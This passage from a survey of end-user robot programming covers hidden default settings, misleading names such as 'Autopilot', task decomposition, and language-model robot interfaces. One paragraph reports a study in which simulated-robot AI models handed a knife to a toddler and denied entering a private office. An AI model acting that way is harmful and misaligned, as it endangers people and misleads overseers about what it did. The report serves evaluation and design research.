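The same 2014 study has a good example of a silent default, a value the software fills in without the user noticing. People taught the robot by moving its arms and saving positions along the way. The software automatically stored each position either relative to a nearby object, so that the position moved with the object, or relative to the robot's base. The screen showed these links as yellow arrows, and users could change them in a menu.

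Ten people aged 19 to 26 each programmed three tasks: moving a sponge to a fixed spot, picking up a plate with one hand while the other held it still, and dropping three toy blocks into a box. All ten got all three tasks to work, taking an average of about 31 minutes in total. The researchers then ran each action in five new layouts. On average, the sponge action worked in 4 of the 5, the blocks action in 3.9 and the plate action in 2.8.

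The most common reason for poor results in the new layouts was a wrong link. Two participants had stored the plate's destination relative to its starting point, so when the plate started in a different place, the robot put it down in the wrong place. They could have corrected this in the menu, but they had tested the action in only one layout and probably never knew about the problem. Nobody had asked them to make the action work in other layouts, so users may be more careful at home than they were in the study. Still, an owner who teaches the robot to put a mug on a shelf will probably test it only once too.

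Later systems kept the idea of storing arm positions relative to objects. Liang, Pellier and colleagues (2021), in *iRoPro*, used it on Baxter, another two-armed robot, and had the software propose preconditions and effects too. The software lists the facts it observes before the demonstration, $O_1$, and those it observes afterwards, $O_2$. Its proposals are

$$\text{pre} = O_1 \setminus O_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{eff} = O_2 \setminus O_1$$

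so the preconditions are the facts that stopped being true, and the effects are the facts that became true. The user then corrects both lists.

This rule misses any precondition that stays true throughout the demonstration. Suppose an owner demonstrates "put the mug in the cupboard" with the cupboard already open. It is open before and after, so the software doesn't list "the cupboard is open" as a precondition, and the robot will later try the action even when the door is shut. To correct this, the owner has to notice that a precondition is missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong one.

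Liang and colleagues tested the system with 21 people, eight of whom had no programming experience. The test had eight tasks, such as swapping two blocks or building a small house from three, and the first two were for practice. The researchers excluded one participant who failed most of the tasks. The other 20 took 41.2 minutes on average for the six main tasks. Half of them received the proposed conditions and half started with an empty list.

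People who were given the proposed conditions tended to leave them unchanged. People who started with an empty list took longer to create an action, because they had to think about what it needed, but were faster at later tasks that required changing the conditions. The two groups took almost the same total time (41.0 and 41.4 minutes). Each group had about ten people, and the first five participants were all in the group with proposals, so these results are only suggestive. They fit the plate example, in which people also accepted what the software had filled in.

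The kinds of object an action accepts can also be a hidden default. In one task, participants had an action that worked on one type of block and needed to use it on another. They only had to widen the action's block-type setting, but 14 of the 20 set out to teach a new action. Similarly, an owner who has seen "put" work with mugs may never try it with a jam jar.

A default that suits one setting can be wrong in another. *Design and Evaluation of a Rapid Programming System for Service Robots* (Huang, Lau and Cakmak, 2016) describes CustomPrograms, a tool for programming Relay, a commercial robot that delivers items to hotel rooms. At first, any action that asked a question waited indefinitely for an answer. When the developers prepared the robot to hand out snacks at a trade show in 2015, they realised that it might ask a question with nobody there and wait forever. They added an optional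 time limit, after which the robot could drive to another spot.

The simplest protection is to show the default settings in the command. Before it moves, the home robot could display "Put the glass in the left cupboard, normal speed, normal handling" and let the owner change each part. This takes one line of text, and the owner can find the "gentle" option without opening a menu.

### Settings that users can't judge

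Making a setting visible doesn't help if people can't tell what value to give it, as with one setting in *RoboFlow*, a visual programming language from 2015. Alexandrova, Tatlock and Cakmak deliberately restricted its users to three kinds of action: handling objects, driving somewhere, and turning the head to look. Handling and driving had built-in checks that users couldn't remove or rearrange. Before handling an object, for instance, the robot checked that it could see the object and reach every arm position. Afterwards, it checked whether the arm had got stuck or the object had slipped.

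Users could adjust only one part of these checks, a "similarity threshold" that determined how closely an object had to match the one in the demonstration. By changing it, the researchers got an action taught on small toy blocks to work on larger blocks, a whiteboard eraser and a sponge, all with the same grip. This is useful, but the number is hard to choose. Raising the threshold made the robot accept less similar objects, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. The threshold also combined several differences into one number, so users couldn't know whether a given value would accept the sponge but reject a tumbler. Alexandrova and colleagues suggest comparing properties such as height separately. For the home robot, a choice between "mugs", "mugs and glasses" and "anything that fits the gripper" would serve the same purpose, and an owner could check each option against what is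 in the cupboard.

The *RoboFlow* user study doesn't settle whether people could have managed the threshold, because participants chose from ready-made actions such as "pick up small object with left arm" and never set one up on the real robot. The nine participants were three roboticists, three experts in programming languages and three non-programmers. After three or four minutes of instruction, they explained one program, repaired a second and wrote a third, taking on average about two and a half, four and six minutes respectively. They made only six errors in total.

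Two of the six errors involved looking. One non-programmer left out some of the steps that turned the robot's head towards the objects, and one programming expert misunderstood how looking at objects related to detecting them. The robot had to see an object before it could handle it, so the user had to supply a step that only the robot needed. The action "Put [object] in [place]" should include the looking step.

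Places can cause similar trouble. To send Relay to a room that a guest had typed in, CustomPrograms users had to join the word "Room", a space and the number into one piece of text. Two of the less experienced participants got this wrong, for example by leaving out the space. The tool also had a block that listed every place the robot knew, which works much better when the choice is known in advance. The home robot can offer a list of named cupboards or let the owner tap one in a picture.

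Keeping a setting from users can also cause problems. CustomPrograms gave them no control over how Relay moved around people, and at the trade show crowds gathered around the robot and stopped it. Huang and colleagues thought it would have made more progress by slowly pushing through. A "push harder" setting would still be a bad idea, because the person setting it can't judge the force on a child's leg. Users could reasonably choose whether a blocked robot waits, asks people to move or turns back, for example.

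### The name as a promise

Huang and colleagues tested CustomPrograms with nine employees of Savioke, the maker of Relay, who weren't software engineers, and nine experienced programmers from outside the company. After a 45-minute tutorial, everyone wrote three programs: a tour of the lobby, a pickup from a guest's room, and a greeting routine that sent the robot to charge when its battery ran low. The employees completed 46% of their programs with no more than minor errors, compared with 77% for the programmers. Most of the employees' mistakes concerned loops and other programming concepts, but one came from a name.

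Relay had an action called "goTo" for driving to a place and one called "goToDock" for connecting to its charger. To dock the robot, four people used "goTo" and chose "PreDockingPose", a spot just in front of the dock where the robot would have stood without charging. Two of them were experienced programmers, so the problem wasn't a lack of skill. The name "goTo" seemed to cover docking, and "PreDockingPose", an engineer's label in the list of places, seemed to confirm it. An action called "charge" would name the result the user wanted, and users outside the company don't need to see "PreDockingPose" in a menu.

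People also assume that a robot has the abilities a verb implies. In an earlier experiment by Liang and colleagues with a partly simulated system, five participants expected Baxter to account for an occupied destination when moving a block, although the action's conditions did not include this. A person told to "move" a block would check for a free space, and these users assumed the robot would too.

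The largest body of evidence on names comes from cars, because manufacturers sell similar functions under very different labels. A "Level 2" system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, each asked about two of five such systems. The drivers heard only each system's name, without the make of car or a description. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Tesla's "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, and 3% with the others.

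Cadillac's "Super Cruise" was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel. It tracked their eyes instead. At least two thirds of the people asked about it did not think hands-free driving was safe. So the names seem to have led people to trust one system too much and, on this point, Super Cruise too little.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey didn't represent the views of Tesla owners. Few respondents had driven a car with such a system, so Tesla was right, but that also makes the survey informative about what people believe before they first use one. A better objection is that many respondents had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as its name.

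The pattern was different among owners. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a 2022 survey of about 600 regular users. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Once people use a system, what it lets them do, such as drive hands-free, probably matters more than its name.

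In a real-road experiment that comes closer to showing the effect of a label, Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, trained 90 drivers to use the same Cadillac with its logos covered. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised its abilities, and half about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits. Both versions contained all the important safety information and nothing false.

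Nearly everyone understood that they had to keep watching the road. But the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car could detect and avoid vehicles beside it, even though every version of the training explicitly said it could not. On a 31-mile drive, this group kept their hands and feet away from the controls more of the time. They were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. Singer and Jenness had predicted that the groups' beliefs would move closer together after the drive, but many differences persisted and some grew.

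The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the rest of the presentation. The AutonoDrive video had a livelier narrator, who hurried through the limitations, and showed a driver smiling with her hands behind her head. The combined result is still useful to a designer, since a robot's owner will also encounter the name alongside a video and a sales pitch. It also shows that a correct sentence in the instructions may not undo the impression the rest of the material creates.

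Regulators have reached similar conclusions about names. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the US road-safety agency NHTSA wrote that "Autopilot" "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" and may lead people to trust the system too much. It noted that rivals generally use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team". In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes it investigated that had enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. Those figures don't measure the effect of the name, because NHTSA also found that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive.

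California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's conclusion that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. The American name stayed the same. Adding "(Supervised)" tells drivers that they have to supervise the car, but the name still promises full self-driving.

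### When the verb covers too much

"Put [object] in [place]" covers more than it seems to, because "put" is one of the broadest verbs in English. People put a mug in a cupboard, a key in a lock, a letter in an envelope and milk in tea. If the robot's menu let the owner combine any object with any place, "put the milk in the mug" would be a valid command. The owner would want the milk poured, but the robot would try to fit the carton into the mug.

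A narrower verb is one solution, though "stand [object] in [place]" sounds odd and doesn't suit a spoon. It is easier to keep "put" and restrict what goes in the brackets. If the list of places contains only shelves, cupboards and the dishwasher, users can't form the sentence about milk. The list of objects can leave out objects that are too wide or known to be too heavy, or show them in grey with the reason.

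The written action will still leave some cases unclear. A mug half full of coffee meets every condition, so the robot would put it in the cupboard without emptying it, which few owners would want. The designer can add "the mug is empty" as a precondition if the camera can see inside, or have the robot ask. Calling the action "tidy up" would make the problem worse, because people would then expect the robot to empty and wash the mug, and perhaps wipe the table.

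The survey method that Teoh used with drivers would work here with little effort. The designer shows each person two of several candidate names, such as "put in", "put away" and "tidy up", without a video or a robot. For each name, the designer asks what would happen if the mug had coffee in it, the cupboard was shut or the object was a 2 kg casserole. The designer then compares the answers with what the robot does in those situations, and counts the things people wrongly expected it to do separately from the abilities they missed.

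## Letting users combine actions and create new ones

"Put [object] in [place]" moves one object, so clearing the table after dinner takes several such actions. Watering the plants requires an action that isn't on the menu. Many tools let people combine actions and create new ones, either by arranging actions on a screen or by moving the robot's arm through a job while the software records it. A new action is only worth keeping if it still works in other combinations and with things in other places, which depends on how its creator divides up the job.

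Suppose an owner wants the robot to move any of four objects to any of five places. Recording every job from start to finish takes 4 × 5 = 20 recordings. If the owner instead makes one recording of picking up each object and one of setting something down in each place, 4 + 5 = 9 are enough, provided the same way of setting down works for all four objects. Adding a sixth place then takes one more recording instead of four.

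### Teaching a robot to mix soil

In *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues (2022) tested whether people divide jobs in this way. Participants guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to mix soil from pots of sand, manure and lime. They could record and name parts of the job, called sub-tasks, and then list these in order for each mixture.

If a user records mixing one scoop of sand with one of manure as a single action, the robot can only repeat that exact mixture. Recording "scoop and pour sand" and "scoop and pour manure" as separate actions lets the robot mix the two in any proportion, but only while the pots stay where they are. If the sand moves, the robot scoops at the old spot and pours nothing into the bowl. Recording "scoop sand" separately from "pour" solves this, because each action then has a single goal that the software can achieve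 wherever the pot or bowl is.

The researchers compared three kinds of recordings by running five participants' recordings on ten tasks, seven of which were new to the robot. The robot completed three tasks with whole-mixture recordings, seven with scoop-and-pour recordings, and all ten with recordings that separated scooping from pouring.

In the first experiment, 28 people began by teaching the same simple mixture three times, and only 10 of them (35.71%) divided the job into parts. They then taught mixtures that varied and a very repetitive one (ten scoops of sand and three of lime), and neither was better than the other at getting people to divide the job. Finally, they read instructions that explained the idea of dividing a job, using cooking eggs as an example, and warned that the robot could not touch two objects in one movement. After that, 24 of the 28 divided the job, but only 7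 divided it finely enough. The most common part was "pick and pour sand", which makes sense as a single step for a person, who would look for the pot without being told to.

A second experiment, with 24 new people, compared ways of helping them teach the robot better. This time the researchers moved the pots between recordings. Everyone first tried without help. Half then watched an expert teach a similar task, which involved touching blocks in a set order. The other half read about a similar task and watched the robot carry out parts like the ones they had taught, after the researchers had moved the bowl and the sand. Finally, everyone watched an expert teach part of the soil task itself.

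All 24 participants divided the job correctly after watching the video of the soil task, compared with 3 of 12 after the video of the similar task and 7 of 12 after the demonstration on the robot. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that people need an expert's example of the exact task, which nobody could provide for every job in every home.

That conclusion is a little too pessimistic. The soil video always came last, when people had already taught the task twice, so practice may explain some of its success. The demonstration on the robot is also more promising than the conclusion suggests, because a designer can show owners what happens when an object moves without knowing what they will teach. With only 12 people in each group, though, the difference between 7 and 3 could easily be chance.

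### Practising on several different tasks

Much of the same team then tried longer training. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction* (Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), 28 people practised by teaching the arm to touch blocks, then taught it four kinds of job: packing boxes, setting a table, mixing soil and dispensing medicine. The researchers balanced the order so that no job always came last. Participants taught each job without help, then watched a video of an expert's solution, so they started each new job with more experience of other jobs but no example for the new one. The session took three hours.

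People got better at dividing the jobs into parts as they went on (p < 0.001). They also took less time and recorded fewer redundant parts, whose results the robot could already achieve with other parts. Those who recorded more parts rated the work as less demanding, so dividing the jobs finely does not seem to have burdened them.

*Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots*, a later journal article by Moorman, Singh and colleagues, brings the three experiments together. It reports that people with this training divided a new job as well as people who had watched an expert teach that same job. It also defines a good part as one that changes some fact about the world and in which the robot changes what it is touching at most once. "Take the mug from the table" meets this definition, but "move the mug from the table to the cupboard" does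 not, because the robot both grips the mug and lets go of it.

This rule helps explain why one similar example failed and several succeeded. A person who sees an expert teach block-touching can't tell which features of the solution also apply to soil. The solutions for boxes, tables and medicine have little in common except the rule. Participants in the longer study also attempted each job before they saw the answer, so they could compare the two. The experiments also used different measures. The 25% success rate after the similar-task video counts only people who got the division completely right, while the later improvement is in a score that can rise even if many people still make mistakes.

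Moorman and colleagues had no group that practised without the videos, so their study can't show whether the videos and the practice were both necessary. Their participants also never saw the robot carry out what they had taught it, though seeing this might have helped them learn faster. Nearly everyone in these experiments was a young adult recruited at a university. Non-experts can evidently learn to build good actions, but three hours of coaching is a lot to ask of someone who has just bought a robot for a simple chore such as putting mugs away.

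### Tools that require a structure

A designer can also build a tool that requires users to divide their programs into tasks. Ritschel, Fronchetti and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can Guided Decomposition Help End-Users Write Larger Block-Based Programs?* for a simulated one-armed mobile robot that moves boxes between workstations. Users snap together blocks such as "pick from" and "place at". In the guided version, they must build every program from named tasks, each limited to one workstation. The screen shows the main program and the selected task side by side. Inside a task, users see only the commands for picking, placing and turning items, and the robot drives between workstations automatically.

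The researchers recruited 92 people with less than a year of programming experience and randomly assigned them to this version or an ordinary one. The ordinary version also let people group blocks under a name, and its tutorial taught them how, but grouping was optional.

| Problem | Ordinary version | Guided version |
|---|---|---|
| Move a stack of boxes at each of four workstations | 71% | 91% |
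| Swap boxes between workstations | 54% | 83% |

Both differences are statistically significant. On a short warm-up problem, over 90% of each group succeeded. The researchers chose the swapping problem because it suits their structure badly, forcing people to write many tiny tasks. Guided users still did much better on it. In the ordinary version, 72% of people solved the swapping problem with one continuous list of blocks.

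People who chose to group their blocks in the ordinary version also succeeded more often (81% versus 52% on the two larger problems), though they may have been better programmers. The random assignment addresses that objection, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the program, because the guided version also handled the driving and hid commands that didn't apply.

The guided users rarely reused what they had made. Two of the four workstations in the first problem needed identical instructions, yet only 14% of guided users wrote them once and used them twice, while most made a second copy. The benefit probably came from seeing a program as four named jobs instead of more than 50 blocks. Copies are harmless in a one-off exercise, but they make a household's routines hard to change because the owner has to correct each copy separately.

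### Steps, rules or goals

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of combining supplied actions. In reinforcement learning, software learns what to do from rewards for reaching a goal, and the researchers wanted to know whether ordinary people could state the goals. They randomly assigned 409 people to one of the four ways, and each person programmed three household tasks for a simulated robot in a four-room home.

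| Style | What the user supplies | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | actions in order, with loops and conditions | 72% | 6.2 | 67.9 |
| If-then rules | what to do when something happens | 68% | 10.2 | 68.9 |
| Goals with actions and facts | desired results, plus everything the robot may do or consider | 51% | 8.7 | 54.5 |
| Goals only | desired results | 60% | 2.8 | 61.6 |

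Asking people to list everything relevant to a goal worked badly, and about half of those who got it wrong had left out a necessary action or fact. Programs that stated only goals were the shortest, but people took about as long to write them as programs in the other styles (roughly five minutes) and got them right significantly less often than sequences.

People did better with goals when the task involved many possibilities. In one task from the study's *Supplementary Material*, the robot has to bring a toy to the playroom, and the toy may start in any room. A sequence has to include a search of the rooms, and rules have to cover what the robot does in each one. With goals, the user only has to say that the toy should end up in the playroom. People who used goals solved this task significantly more often than people who wrote rules. Ayalew and colleagues also describe goals as better than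 sequences for such tasks, but that difference wasn't significant.

Each programming style had its own typical mistakes. In tasks that never end, such as staying out of a person's way, more than a third of the people whose sequences failed had used no loop. People who wrote rules often wrote two that conflicted, or confused an event (a person enters the kitchen) with a state (a person is in the kitchen). Of the people who wrote incorrect goals-only programs, 34% had listed every step as a goal instead of stating the final result.

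Other users wrote reasonable goals that didn't match what the robot could sense. The simulated robot could see only the room it was in and had no memory. It could confirm that the kitchen was free of toys only while it was in the kitchen, but people expect the robot to be elsewhere after it carries out the last toy. The researchers suggest giving the robot a memory, which seems better than teaching users to work around the lack of one.

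### Distill: from a list of steps to the user's goal

If people write steps even when a tool asks for goals, the software can accept the steps and work out the goals from them. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, designed a procedure for this. In their example, a nurse tells a robot to get medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand the medication to the patient. A robot that follows these steps exactly will go to the empty room before turning back, even if it meets the patient in the hallway on the way. The nurse probably mentioned the room only because the patient was supposed to be there.

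The procedure has five phases:

1. The user describes the task in their own words.
2. The user builds a list of steps from a menu, such as "grab ibuprofen", "move to intensive care" and "deliver ibuprofen to the doctor".
3. The software removes steps that a later step implies. The robot can't deliver ibuprofen without getting it and finding the doctor, so only the delivery stays. The user can restore what the software removed, or remove more.
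4. For each remaining step, the user chooses between the action and its outcome. If all that matters is that the doctor has the ibuprofen, the robot may ask a nurse to hand it over.
5. The user groups the steps by priority. The robot may do the steps within a group in any order.

Li and Porfirio tried language models for the third phase but found them unreliable at it, so they used a conventional planning algorithm.

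In an online test, 61 people tried the procedure with a simulated hospital. About half had the set task of getting ibuprofen to the patient and an X-ray file to the doctor in intensive care. The others made up their own tasks. For the set task, people wrote 9.5 steps on average, and the software cut these to 4.5, although two deliveries would have been enough. For people's own tasks, it cut the average from 5.9 steps to 3.1.

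The researchers then moved the objects around in the simulation and counted the steps the robot would need. For the set task, it needed an average of 25.1 steps with the original lists, 19.6 with the filtered lists, and 17.8 with the lists from the fourth phase. For people's own tasks, the number fell less, from 11.5 to 9.5. Most of the improvement came from the automatic filtering, which requires no effort from the user.

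The filter can't repair a mistaken list. Of the 28 people given the set task, 7 wrote lists that missed at least one of the two goals, and their lists still missed it after filtering. The step counts for the set task exclude these 7 people.

Some users didn't want to leave the choices to the robot. Among those working on their own tasks, 40% restored at least one step that the software had removed. One participant working on the set task expected a robot to make even more mistakes than people do, and wrote that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me". Another wanted medication to go to the doctor rather than directly to a patient, to avoid liability. A third put the patient's medicine before the doctor's file, although the researchers had not specified which should come first.

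Li and Porfirio found no clear benefit from letting users correct the filter, but recommend keeping this option so that people stay in control. Their measures favor short lists, so they could hardly have shown a benefit. Restoring a step makes a list longer, even when the user has a good reason for it. For example, an owner might tell the home robot to go through the hall on its way to the cupboard because a baby is asleep in the living room. A planner would delete that step as an unnecessary detour.

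### Programming a robot on the spot

While Distill removes steps that people wrote, other tools add steps that people left out, so that someone can quickly give a robot a new job wherever they are. *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (Stegner, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studies one of these, a tablet tool called Tabula. The user speaks a command and draws a route on a floor plan, and the software combines the two. For example, if the user says "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draws a line from the garage to the kitchen, Tabula infers that the robot should grab the groceries in the garage and put them in a kitchen cabinet.

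The researchers gave 21 people 26 minutes of tutorial videos, then had them program a robot to help prepare for a party. The participants rated the tool's usability fairly well (69.9 out of 100), but 11 of them would have preferred to give instructions step by step. One wanted to send the robot to the garage, tell it to take the groceries, and then draw the way to the kitchen. The version in the study required the spoken command first, which another participant called "backwards".

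Eleven people liked the added steps and 13 disliked them, with 4 people in both groups. Those who liked them said that the tool showed common sense and saved them work. Those who disliked them felt that they had lost control, or doubted that the robot knew enough. One pointed out that a kitchen is big and its owner may care where the groceries go. Of the seven people who knew no programming language, only one liked the added steps. Seven people are too few to prove anything, but the result should worry designers who add automation to help beginners.

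The study's participants never saw a robot carry out a program, so they judged the software's additions by reading a list of the resulting steps. They used this list to find mistakes and to learn how the tool worked. Stegner and colleagues recommend marking which steps came from the user and which from the software, explaining the added steps, and letting the user change them.

### What to supply, what to teach and what to leave open

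For the home robot, the designer should supply "pick up", "put in" and the combined "put away" ready-made, since few people divide the task this way without help. The designer should also supply actions that repeat, such as "put away every mug on the table", so that the owner doesn't have to write a loop. For longer routines, the tool could use the guided structure and give each part of the kitchen its own named job, such as "at the table" and "at the sink". When an owner copies a job, the tool should offer to link the copies, because most people won't think of reusing the original.

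Owners need teaching only if they record their own movements, such as tipping a watering can. Three hours of varied practice may well be worthwhile for a carer or warehouse worker who will create actions every week, but a household needs something shorter. After the first recording, the software could simulate the robot missing the watering can because it has been moved, then suggest recording "pick up the can" and "water the plant" separately. Nobody has yet shown that this is enough, so the designer should test it with owners who have had no other training.

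The robot can choose the order of the steps, the route and which mug to take first unless the owner decides otherwise. The owner should still be able to write a list of steps, since most people seem to think about a job that way. The robot can reply with a shorter version, "All mugs and glasses in the cupboard, in any order", and show which steps it dropped and which it added. If the owner taps "through the hall" to keep it, the robot should treat that route as part of the job, even when a shorter one is free.

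## Taking requests in ordinary language

A menu that offers "put [object] in [place]" can prevent an owner from asking for milk in a mug. If the designer replaces the menu with a text box or a microphone, the owner can ask for that or anything else, including a sliced apple, which the home robot has no way to produce. The owner also no longer sees a list of options, so someone who had never thought of having the robot load the dishwasher may not learn that it can.

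Sentences also leave out details that a menu would require the owner to choose. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move the object left", which doesn't specify which object the speaker means, how far it should go or whose left it is. The software has to guess these details or ask the owner for them.

### A language model that calls actions

Many systems give a language model a fixed set of actions and have it choose among them. SHRIMP, which controls two robot arms at a table, works like this:

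1. A camera locates the objects.
2. The software sends a language model the user's request, the positions of the objects, a description of the arms and the list of available actions.
3. The model returns a sequence of actions with their parameters filled in.
4. Ordinary software checks the sequence. If a hand would close too far from its object, the software corrects the position. If the two arms would come too close together, it adds a retreat, and if an arm would hit something on the way, it raises the path.
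5. The robot runs the low-level functions inside each action. "Pick and place" contains nine of them, seven of which are movements to a new position.

If the designer puts the plan on the screen, the user can read it before the robot moves. Software can also reject calls to actions the robot doesn't have. But a plan to pick up the milk carton and place it in the mug uses a real action and two real objects, so it could pass that check even though the user wants the milk poured.

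### A model that turns the request into movement

A robot foundation model, also called a vision-language-action model, is a general model trained on many tasks that turns an instruction and camera images into robot movement. An interview in Scientific American, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, describes how engineers train a robot this way. A person guides the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and the engineers train a model on the recordings. When an owner later asks the robot to put a mug in the cupboard, the model uses the request and the current camera images to produce a short stretch of movement, then repeats the process with new images.

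This leaves the user much less to inspect. The user can see only the request and the movement once it has begun, with no list of steps in between and no precondition, such as "the hand is empty", that could explain a refusal. The designer can add separate checks, such as measuring the vase before the arm moves, or rehearse the movement in a simulator, but the model doesn't provide either.

Some systems combine the two designs by having a language model break the request into short instructions for a model trained to move the robot. According to Anthropic, language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Users can read the instructions, but one such as "pick up the glass" is still only a request. It states no conditions, and the movement model isn't guaranteed to carry it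 out.

Asking the robot what it did is a poor substitute for a list of steps. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, one model brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs, and another denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often failures would happen in ordinary use. But the results do mean that a sensible conversation with a robot is weak evidence of how it will act.

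### The habitability gap

*Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (Moore, 2016) argues that people expect more of a talking machine than it can deliver, and calls the result a "habitability gap". *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (Moore, 2019) claims that usability drops as a speech system becomes more flexible. A machine that understands ten fixed phrases is easy to learn, but when a machine accepts many more sentences, users can't tell which ones will fail until they try them.

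Moore's evidence comes from voice assistants such as the Amazon Echo. Owners tended to settle on formulaic phrases and a few uses that worked, so they never discovered much of what the device could do. Moore suspects there may be a fundamental limit to conversation between partners as unequal as a person and a machine, and suggests that designers study how people talk to children, non-native speakers and dogs.

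Huang and Moore (2024), in *Freedom comes at a cost?*, had 52 people each hold three conversations with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot answered science and maths questions in one conversation, told jokes in another, and hosted a multiple-choice quiz in the third. The researchers also varied whether its face and voice resembled an adult, a child or a machine.

The science robot let people ask whatever they liked within its subject, and the interviews suggest that it caused the most stress. Some participants couldn't think of anything to ask. One asked it to do a sum and felt stupid because they already knew the answer. When the robot failed to reply properly, people couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the question or couldn't find an answer. They felt more relaxed with the quiz robot, which led the conversation and offered them options.

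That fits the habitability gap, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The "freedom" in the title is mainly the designer's freedom to combine faces, voices and behaviour. The three roles also differed in subject, in how much emotion the robot showed and in who asked the questions, so the stress may have come from having to invent questions or from the robot's poor answers. The stress wasn't clear in the ratings after the conversations, when people liked and trusted the three roles about equally and rated the science robot as more competent than the joke robot (3.36 against 2.89 out of 5). Most participants were young adults, and the researchers recruited all of them on a university campus.

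The robot's dialogue software also predates ChatGPT. A current language model would answer nearly all the science questions, so a robot that only talks would come much closer to doing what people expect. For a robot with an arm, better language understanding can create new false expectations, because fluent replies encourage people to assume it has other skills when its gripper works no better than before.

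### SkillComposer: building reusable skills from requests

Three systems from 2026 restore some structure between the user's sentence and the robot's movement. Woods and Seifi's *SkillComposer* (2026) starts with five functions: get information, move to an object, move to a position, grasp and release. One language model writes a program from these functions, and a second judges whether the program does what the user asked. If it doesn't, the first model revises it, up to five times. The system stores all accepted programs, searches them for recurring sequences and turns these into reusable skills. A language model then names the skills, for example "hand object to user".

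Woods and Seifi tested two parts of the system, a second model's checks and reusable skills, separately and together in simulation. On requests such as feeding someone a peach and then a banana, the plain model succeeded in 2% of runs. Adding only the skills raised this to 4%, while adding only the checks raised it to 98%. With both, the system succeeded every time, and its programs were about half as long as with the checks alone.

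The reusable skills may even lower the success rate for some requests. For requests about spatial relations, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can, success was 76% with the checks alone and 40% with the checks and skills together. The results varied widely, so this could be chance, but a designer should look for the same effect before adopting the method.

Twelve people with little or no experience of programming or robotics then used both SkillComposer and the plain model to control a simulated caregiving robot. Half of the comparison came out clearly in SkillComposer's favour:

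| Task | Success, plain model | Success, SkillComposer | Requests, plain model | Requests, SkillComposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | 50% | 92% | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Prepare a meal | 92% | 92% | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Feed a person | 75% | 67% | 6.6 | 3.5 |

Eleven of the 12 participants preferred SkillComposer. Its usability score was also higher (72.1 against 61.4), but the difference was not statistically significant. With the plain model, people began by asking for things like swapping a knife and a spoon, and gradually learned to ask for one movement at a time. This is a small example of the habitability gap, because the text box accepted the longer requests without warning that they would fail. Feeding often needed small corrections at the end, so it went slightly better with the plain model, which responded faster.

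Both versions had the same screen, which listed the functions after each run, so we can't learn from the study whether seeing the skills helps anybody. If a designer put the skills on a menu, one that the owner had come to rely on could change or disappear, because the system works out its set of skills again after every accepted request.

### SHRIMP: a plan the user can edit

SHRIMP shows its plan before the arms move. Users can open an action such as "pour" to see the steps inside it, change the order or the positions, and watch simulated arms carry out the result. Schroder and colleagues had each of 35 people do one of three jobs (setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing up) with three versions of the system. One hid the plan, so people could change it only by rewriting their request. Another showed the actions but didn't let people open or edit them. The third was the full system.

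People felt more in control with the full system than with the version that hid the plan (3.50 against 3.15 out of 5, p = 0.007) and found it more transparent (4.77 against 4.34, p = 0.026). The full system was more demanding than the version that only showed the plan, but the difference was significant only for clearing up, the easiest job. The three versions did not differ significantly in usability or in how much of the job people completed.

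Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to edit the plan as well as see it, but their data support a weaker claim. The view-only version was not significantly better than the version that hid the plan, and the full system was not significantly better than the view-only version. The study therefore leaves open whether a read-only plan helps.

What the participants said and did is at least as useful as the ratings. One said that entering a position was much easier than describing it in words. Others typed instructions, such as to move the bowl three inches to the left, when they could have changed the number directly. The researchers suggest that people may not know which number corresponds to "next to". Letting the home robot's owner tap the spot in a picture would avoid this problem.

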